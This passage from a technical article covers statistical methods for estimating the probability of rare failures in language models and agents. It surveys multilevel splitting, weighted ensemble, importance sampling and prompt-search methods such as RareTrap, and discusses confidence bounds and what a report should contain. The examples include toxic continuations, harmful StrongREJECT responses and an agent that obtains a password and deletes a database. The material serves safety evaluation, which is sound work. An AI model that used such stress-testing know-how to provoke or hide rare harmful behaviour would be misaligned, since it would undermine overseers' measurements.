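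Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng introduced a similar method for single responses, adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, in August 2026. According to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), it trains twist functions on samples with progressively higher classifier scores. This helps only if the score starts to rise before the event becomes common in the samples.

Xun and colleagues doubt that such scores are usually available. They argue that most unwanted behaviours are binary, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, and that a graded signal needs careful design for each behaviour. This objection is serious for a slur in a short reply, which may have no warning signs. It is weaker for a long agent run, because some binary failures follow visible steps, such as obtaining a password.

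Their benchmark shows how badly training can go without a graded signal. It has 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behaviour such as swearing, and the behaviours' probabilities range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, writes responses of at most 50 tokens. Each method has to produce samples that resemble the model's own rare responses, using only a yes-or-no label for each response.

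No earlier training method, including learning twist functions, beat simply collecting genuine examples and fine-tuning the model on them. That approach needed about a million model calls to match methods that use little compute, such as writing a system prompt. The training methods usually did worst on the rarest behaviours, where they had found few examples to learn from.

These results concern samplers that replace the original model, so they don't rule out using the same predictors as progress scores. A predictor might still rank most partial responses correctly even if its gaps could make a sampler miss whole kinds of failure. But the shortage of examples affects both uses.

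### The toxic story experiment

Liu and colleagues compared several scores for weighted ensemble on the toxic story task, where random bins had performed poorly. In this task, the four-layer model TinyStories-33M continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in the living room. Each continuation was 20 tokens long and counted as toxic if a classifier scored it at 3 or more.

Liu and colleagues repeated the estimate with 40 random seeds for each score. Each repetition kept 14,336 partial responses and resampled them every four tokens. The reference probability is again 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, from about a million direct samples. Efficiency in the table is the variance of direct sampling with 14,336 responses divided by the variance of the weighted ensemble estimate, so a value above 1 means weighted ensemble has the lower variance.

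| Score for sorting partial responses | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Repetitions with a zero estimate | Toxic share of final responses | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3 activations of the latest token, then toxicity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
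| Layer 3 and 4 activations of the latest token, then toxicity | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4 activations averaged over all new tokens, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

The last three scores switch from activations to toxicity at the eighth token. With the best of them, the estimate from one repetition still has a standard deviation 1.6 times the probability being estimated, so reducing the error to 10% would take about 260 repetitions, or 3.7 million responses. Direct sampling would need about 8.1 million, so the saving is useful but modest.

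The average estimates give little evidence about which score is better. Liu and colleagues report that these estimates differ from the reference probability by 1.0% for one score and 4.2% for another. Both differences are well within the error of the reference probability, which is based on about 13 toxic responses and so has a relative error of 28% and a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

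When runs were split using the toxicity score, nearly all the final responses were toxic and the estimated probability of failure was seldom zero. Direct sampling with the same number of responses would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. Yet splitting had 2.6 times the variance of direct sampling, so a method can produce many failures and still estimate their probability imprecisely.

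The choice of bins suggests an explanation. Liu and colleagues put the toxicity score's bin boundaries at the median, the 75th percentile, and so on, so each boundary halves the share of responses above it. This makes at least 12 bins, and each occupied bin gets about the same number of copies. The lower half of the responses has half the total weight but receives at most a twelfth of the copies, so each of those copies has a weight of at least 6/14,336, or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. If one of them turns toxic in the last four tokens, the estimate for that repetition is more than 30 times the true probability.

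One such repetition among 40 would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than the toxicity score's total standard deviation. The scores that begin with activations use the same toxicity bins later, so they have the same risk. Much of the gap between 0.38 and 2.16 may therefore be due to luck.

Liu and colleagues also found separate evidence that activations help. They estimated how much each checkpoint contributes to the variance, using the formula given earlier, and most checkpoints contributed less with the scores that begin with activations than with the toxicity score. This agrees with their explanation that a toxicity classifier can infer little from a few harmless-looking words.

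But the size of the improvement is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe 16 ways of summarising the model's activations and attention, with several rules for when to switch, but they selected only three combinations for the table. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. The percentages of zero estimates are also multiples of 1/34 instead of 1/40, so some repetitions may be missing. The efficiency figures are based on the number of generated responses and leave out the computation needed to score them.

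### Larger models and other methods

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, on harmful requests from the standard StrongREJECT set. A second model rated how harmful each response was. The activation method averaged over all new tokens in the final layer, then switched to the harm rating after 96 tokens. They ran each method five times, with 1,024 responses each time, and used 10,000 direct samples as the reference.

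| Request | Reference probability | Harm rating only | Activations, then harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0177 | 0.0223 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0206 | 0.0319 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0040 | 0.0031 |

The estimates that began with activations were closer to the reference in all three cases. Estimates using the harm rating alone averaged 32% too low for disinformation and 46% too low for hate. This is consistent with apparent bias, but five repetitions can't establish the cause. The experiment also doesn't show how either score would perform on one-in-a-million failures, because these failures are much more common. Among 1,024 ordinary responses, we would expect about 27, 39 and 3 harmful ones.

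In the toxic story experiment, Liu and colleagues also ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the importance sampler of Angell and colleagues. Each method used 10,240 responses for training and 4,096 for the estimate. The standard deviation was 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ for the importance sampler. Direct sampling with all 14,336 responses would give a smaller standard deviation than either method.

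Angell and colleagues report much better results in their own tests, matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The toxic story event is about eight times rarer, and the comparison by Liu and colleagues includes the computation used to train the method. Either difference could affect the results, so neither result establishes how well the sampler works in general.

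Yang and colleagues have the strongest results for very rare events, again with importance sampling. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

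The method learns from a surrogate, a smooth function that rises as the model's probabilities shift towards the event, and needs no examples of the event. This suggests that a well-designed graded signal can be used in place of example failures when nobody has observed any. But a surrogate for the presence of a word is much easier to write than one for a chain of tool calls that deletes a database.

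The data that Xun and colleagues released would make a better test of progress scores than a reference with 13 hits. They drew 50 million responses for each of 20 prompts and labelled them all. Even a behaviour with probability 1 in 100,000 appears about 500 times, which reduces the error of the reference to under 5%. A tester could run splitting with several scores on those prompts and compare the estimates with the known probabilities.

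### Splitting over prompts is a different problem

Some methods with similar names split over inputs instead of continuing a run. RareTrap (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*) first draws a vector of random numbers and converts it into a prompt. The model under test always chooses its most likely next token, so the same vector always leads to the same response. The failure is a severe waste of resources, such as a response that exceeds a certain length.

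RareTrap sets its thresholds from the responses already generated, as adaptive splitting does. To get new samples above a threshold, it makes small random changes to the vectors that produced the most severe responses, generates complete new responses, and rejects any that fall below the threshold. In tests on ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found severe cases and estimated their probability with as few as 200 evaluations.

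Its score doesn't have to predict failure, which makes scoring easier than it is for an agent's progress. The score measures a finished response, and a high value is itself the failure. The resulting probability is also different, because it measures how often prompts from an artificial distribution lead to the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how common the behaviour is in real use.

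Parulekar and Liu's activation method also estimates a probability over random inputs, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When the error measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate.

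A third approach keeps the prompt fixed but doesn't continue runs in the ordinary way. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses transition path sampling, which repeatedly alters part of a response and accepts or rejects the change. The sampling favours high-scoring responses, and a later calculation corrects for that. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this method never reached events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the local changes, which make it hard to reach an isolated group of failures from other responses. Splitting has a related weakness, since it needs some run to move towards such a group by chance.

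### Scores that depend on time

An example shows why a score should include the time left, as the adaptive method allows. Suppose an agent must take several more steps before it can delete the database, and each turn has a 5% chance of completing the next step. The chance that it finishes before the time limit depends on both the steps and the turns that remain:

| Steps left | Turns left | Chance of finishing in time |
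|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7% |

A score that counts completed steps puts the last case above the first, although the last case is about a tenth as likely to end in failure. A score based on the chance of finishing in time ranks these two correctly and puts the other three cases at nearly the same level. This score falls whenever a turn passes without progress, but the adaptive algorithm allows that.

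How much this matters depends on the algorithm. Weighted ensemble compares runs at the same checkpoint, so they all have the same time left if they share a turn limit. Adaptive multilevel splitting compares runs by their highest scores, which one run may reach at turn 5 and another at turn 28, so a score has to mean the same thing at every turn.

That makes it harder to switch scores partway through. Liu and colleagues can use activation clusters first and toxicity later because each set of bins applies only at its own checkpoint. With the adaptive algorithm, the tester would have to put the two scores on a common scale, for example by estimating the chance of failure for each score value at each turn. Unlike in the earlier yes-or-no example, this calibration can change the order of the runs, so it may reduce the variance.

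### Cheap scores in place of costly ones

If a good score takes a lot of computation, the algorithm can mostly use an approximation that takes less. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2023) does this for scores that require a long numerical calculation. It uses a bound on the approximation's error to decide how far to raise the level before improving the approximation. A related method in *Adaptive Reduced Tempering For Bayesian inverse problems and rare event simulation* (2024) reduced the computation for a problem involving a differential equation almost tenfold at comparable accuracy.

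A small classifier that imitates a judge has no such error bound, but the tester can still use it as a filter that chooses which turns the judge rates. Suppose that judging a turn takes as much compute as producing it, that the filter takes 2% as much, and that it sends one turn in ten to the judge. Scoring then adds 12% to the run's compute, compared with 100% if the judge rated every turn. Turns that the filter doesn't send can keep the judge's most recent rating. The combined score still uses only what has happened so far, so the estimate remains unbiased if the tester never retires failed runs.

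A filter can react too late. If it looks for passwords, the judge first reads the transcript after the agent has found one, and only then can it detect a misreading from ten turns earlier. Detecting the misreading that late barely reduces the variance, as calculated earlier. Before relying on a filter, the tester should send the judge a random sample of the turns the filter rejected, especially early ones. If none of 300 such turns gets a high rating, the share that should have reached the judge is probably below 1%. Even a share that small may be too large if most failures begin with the same rare kind of turn.

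## How to tell whether an estimate can be trusted

Nobody can measure how good a progress score is before using it, so a tester has to judge an estimate mainly by repeating the whole algorithm. This is difficult because most repetitions give an estimate below the true probability, a problem called apparent bias. If a batch of repetitions happens to contain no unusually large estimate, the estimates in it will also vary too little.

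In the password example, the true rate is 10.9 in 100,000. Suppose the tester makes ten repetitions with 100 initial runs each, and uses so many clones that the last stage adds almost no noise. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 initial runs has both the password and the misreading. In that case, the ten estimates average about 0.9 in 100,000, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.6 in 100,000. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, and when it misses, it is nearly always narrow and far too low.

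### How far the typical estimate falls below the average

In the log-normal limit for an ideal score, the scatter is set by σ², which is ln(1/*p*) divided by the number of runs. The median estimate is exp(−σ²/2) times the true value, so it falls further below that value as the scatter grows. The limit also gives the share of repetitions whose estimates fall below the true value, and the share with the largest estimates that together contribute half of the average.

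| σ² | Median estimate, relative to the truth | Repetitions below the truth | Largest repetitions that supply half the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 57% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 69% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.011 | 93% | 0.13% |

The first row of the table corresponds to 100 runs and a failure probability of one in a million. With an ideal score, the scatter in the last two rows would occur only with two or three runs, but a poor score can cause as much scatter with hundreds. In the last row, about one repetition in 740 gives an estimate at least 90 times the true probability, and these repetitions contribute half the average. A batch of 100 repetitions has an 87% chance of containing none of them. Estimates from a poor score may not be log-normal, so the table can't be used to correct them.

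*Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (Cérou, Martel and Rousset, 2022) traces much of the variance to a few "lucky" runs, which first reach some critical level in a state unusually likely to lead to the rare event. The paper's formula applies when the number of runs grows without limit before the event becomes rarer. The case with a fixed number of runs is an open problem, so a tester can't use the theory to work out how many runs are enough.

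### What unbiasedness guarantees

Unbiasedness does give one guarantee that holds however skewed the estimates are. An estimate is never negative and its mean is *p*, so it can't often be much larger than *p*. If it were at least 20*p* more than one time in 20, those repetitions alone would push the mean above *p*. This is Markov's inequality:

$$P(\hat p \ge 20\,p) \le \frac{1}{20}$$

We can be at least 95% confident that the true failure rate is more than one twentieth of a single estimate. For example, if the estimate is 1 in 10,000, we can be at least 95% confident that the agent fails in more than 5 runs in a million. The tester must decide which repetition to use before seeing the results, because this guarantee doesn't apply to the largest of 20 estimates. The program must also have no errors that raise the estimate, such as choosing failed runs as parents.

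Independent repetitions can improve the factor of 20. The product of *m* independent estimates has mean *p*ᵐ, and applying Markov's inequality to the product gives

$$p > \frac{(\hat p_1 \hat p_2 \cdots \hat p_m)^{1/m}}{20^{1/m}}$$

The numerator is the geometric mean of the estimates, and for ten repetitions the denominator is only 1.35. But a single estimate of zero makes this bound zero, and therefore useless. To allow for zeros, the tester can pick a candidate rate *p*₀ and multiply the factors ½ + ½(*p̂*ᵢ/*p*₀) from all the repetitions. If the true rate is *p*₀ or lower, this product has a mean of at most 1, so the tester can rule out *p*₀ at 95% confidence when the product is 20 or more. For example, eight estimates of 10 in a million and two zeros rule out any rate up to about 4 in a million. Applying Markov's inequality to their average rules out only rates up to 0.4 in a million.

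There is no matching upper bound, because an unbiased algorithm can return zero almost every time. So a low or zero estimate alone cannot show that an agent is safe.

An upper bound requires knowing something about the variance. If the relative variance is at most *v*, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

$$p < \frac{\hat p}{1-\sqrt{19\,v}} \qquad \text{if } v < \tfrac{1}{19}$$

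For a relative error of 10%, the true rate is less than 1.8 times the estimate. Above a relative error of about 23%, the inequality gives no bound. The tester can't replace *v* with the variance measured in the same repetitions, because apparent bias makes that variance too small.

### Upper bounds from clean records

Direct sampling does give an upper bound without any knowledge of the variance. If the failure rate is *p*, then *N* independent runs all avoid failure with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

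$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

at 95% confidence. A splitting computation also provides this bound, because every repetition starts with ordinary runs. If 20 repetitions start 1,000 runs each and none of those 20,000 runs fails, the rate is below 1.5 in 10,000, whatever the final estimates are. To get the bound down to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs.

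The certificates in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* give much lower bounds than the same number of complete runs would. In the four-milestone record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse, the agent failed ten attempts at each milestone. With 97.5% confidence, the probability of passing all four in a single run is at most 0.0881⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Forty complete runs without a success would give a bound of 0.0881 at the same confidence. Matching the certificate's bound would take about 61,000 complete runs without a success.

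The gain comes from assumptions about the agent:

- Attempts from the prepared state at each milestone succeed independently with a fixed probability, and the tester chooses the number of attempts in advance.
- The agent must pass every milestone in order, with no other route to the goal.
- Every attempt counts towards a stated budget, and a failed attempt erases as much progress as the model specifies.
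- The transport assumption holds, so no history gives the agent a better chance at the next milestone than the prepared state did.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that shows how much the transport assumption matters. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and nothing is assumed about how those failures depend on each other, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system.

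The assumption that failures erase progress also affects how much testing is needed. Suppose a tester wants 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones within a million attempts. The tester needs about 1,200 unsuccessful test attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but about 16 million if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

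Splitting doesn't need the transport assumption, but the estimate's only upper bound is the one from the initial runs. The tester also has to rely on checks that can find faults but can't rule them out.

### Checks and what they can miss

| Check | What a bad result suggests | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across whole independent repetitions | High variance | A route to failure that no repetition found |
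| Several scores that read different information | Too few repetitions, or a program error | A danger that none of the scores detects |
| More runs per repetition | Smaller repetitions missed a route | Routes that are still too rare |
| Number of distinct ancestors of the failed runs | The estimate depends on a few initial runs | Kinds of ancestor that never appeared |
| Share of zero estimates | Frequent extinction | Large scatter among the other estimates |
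| Direct sampling of a commoner failure | An error in the program or in restoring runs | Errors that grow as the failure becomes rarer |

Repeated estimates are independent only if each one starts from new initial runs. Lopes and Lelièvre estimated how often a small molecule changes shape by drawing 500 starting points from a long simulation and using the same 500 for all 1,000 repetitions. Two different scores gave probabilities that agreed with each other, but for some sets of starting points neither matched direct simulation. The chance of a transition varied greatly between starting points, so more repetitions from an unrepresentative set could not correct the error. When they drew 500 new points before each repetition, the probabilities agreed with direct simulation.

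Someone testing an agent may want to save money in the same way, by storing one batch of ordinary runs and starting every repetition from it. If that batch contained no run with both the password and the misreading, every repetition would give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, whichever progress score was used.

Comparing estimates made with different progress scores is useful because they must have the same mean if the program is correct. When their intervals don't overlap, the tester should look for an error and then run more repetitions. If there is no error, the higher estimate is probably closer to the true value, since large overestimates are rare.

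Agreement between estimates from different scores is much weaker evidence. In the two-route experiment, both scores, horizontal position and closeness to the right well, undervalued the upper route. If we leave out the 1,000 largest of the six million estimates for each score, the averages are 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ and 0.9 × 10⁻¹¹. These agree closely, but the full average from the better score is 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, six to seven times higher. A tester with a smaller batch that lacked those rare large estimates would have taken the agreement as confirmation.

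Two judges built on the same model may miss the same failures, and so may two counts of the commands an agent runs. Combining scores based on different evidence is better, for example one that rates the transcript, one that checks files and running processes, and one that tracks what the agent believes it has permission to do.

The standard way to combine several sets of estimates gives more weight to sets with a smaller measured variance. Here that would favour the sets that missed a route, because their estimates are both too low and too consistent. Fixing the weights in advance keeps the combined estimate unbiased.

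When the tester increases the number of runs per repetition, the average should stay the same within its error, but the median may rise. A large rise in the median means that repetitions with fewer runs often missed something. Rolland and Simonnet warn that with a poor score, the estimates can converge much more slowly than under the usual square-root rule, so a stable result after doubling the runs is only mildly reassuring.

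The number of ancestors shows how much independent evidence a repetition contains. If all the failed runs descend from two or three initial runs, the estimate is fragile, even if there are hundreds of failures. But having many ancestors doesn't guarantee that the sample includes every important kind of failure. Yang and colleagues describe the same limitation in importance sampling, where the effective sample size (a measure of how evenly the weights are spread) can stay high even when the sample misses a whole group of failures.

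The better score in the two-route experiment produced more zero estimates, so the number of zeros is hard to interpret. It also helps to calculate how much of the average comes from the largest estimate. If one repetition out of 20 supplies most of the average, the confidence interval is unreliable.

### Tests with a known answer

Direct sampling can check the program on a more common event, such as the agent obtaining write access. This detects large errors in weighting or restoring, and the control test for restoring also covers some of these faults. But an error that is small for a moderately likely event can be large for a rarer one. In the experiment on mishandled ties, the same mistake made the estimate of the larger probability only 9% too low but halved the estimate of the smaller one. Detecting the 9% error reliably would take about 3 million direct runs. Testing the splitting program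 on a simple random process with a known probability is much faster, because millions of repetitions take little time.

Yang and colleagues show how to run such a test on a language model at very low probabilities. Suppose the event is the appearance of a chosen token. For each ordinary response, the tester takes the model's probability of writing that token next at every position up to its first appearance, and adds these probabilities up. The average of these sums over many responses is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and every response contributes to it even if the token never appears. For the rarest such events that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-2 Small, this reference estimate had a relative standard error of 0.74%.

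The method extends to several tokens in a fixed order. This suits splitting because the number of those tokens written so far is a natural progress score. The tester needs access to token probabilities, and the test checks only the copying and weighting, not whether the score for the real failure is any good.

Yang and colleagues summarise the errors in such a test by the number of factors of ten within which 95% of repeated estimates fall. They avoid the mean squared relative error because it can look small until one extreme estimate appears. An estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the sum of squared relative errors, while an underestimate adds at most 1. But a measure based on logarithms is infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose one that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse underestimating a risk is than overestimating it.

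### What to report

Bréhier and colleagues recommend handling ties strictly, running many small repetitions, and varying the score, the number of runs and the number retired per round. They also advise adding repetitions at least until the intervals from different scores overlap.

The intervals from different scores may overlap early if every score has missed the same route to failure. Stopping as soon as they overlap can also bias the average, because the results then determine the number of repetitions. To avoid this bias, a tester can use the overlap to plan the computation, then run a fixed number of new repetitions and report only those.

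A report of the estimate should state:

- the task, the agent's version and the exact definition of failure, including any simulated users or services;
- what each clone restored, and the result of the control test;
- the scores, the number of runs, the number retired per round and the rule for ties, and which of these the tester chose after seeing results;
- the estimate from every repetition, including zeros, with the average, the median and the share of the average that comes from the largest estimate;
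- the number of distinct ancestors of the failed runs in each repetition;
- the lower bound from unbiasedness and the upper bound from the initial runs, separately from any interval that relies on the measured variance;
- the results of tests with a known answer, and the total computation, including trial repetitions.
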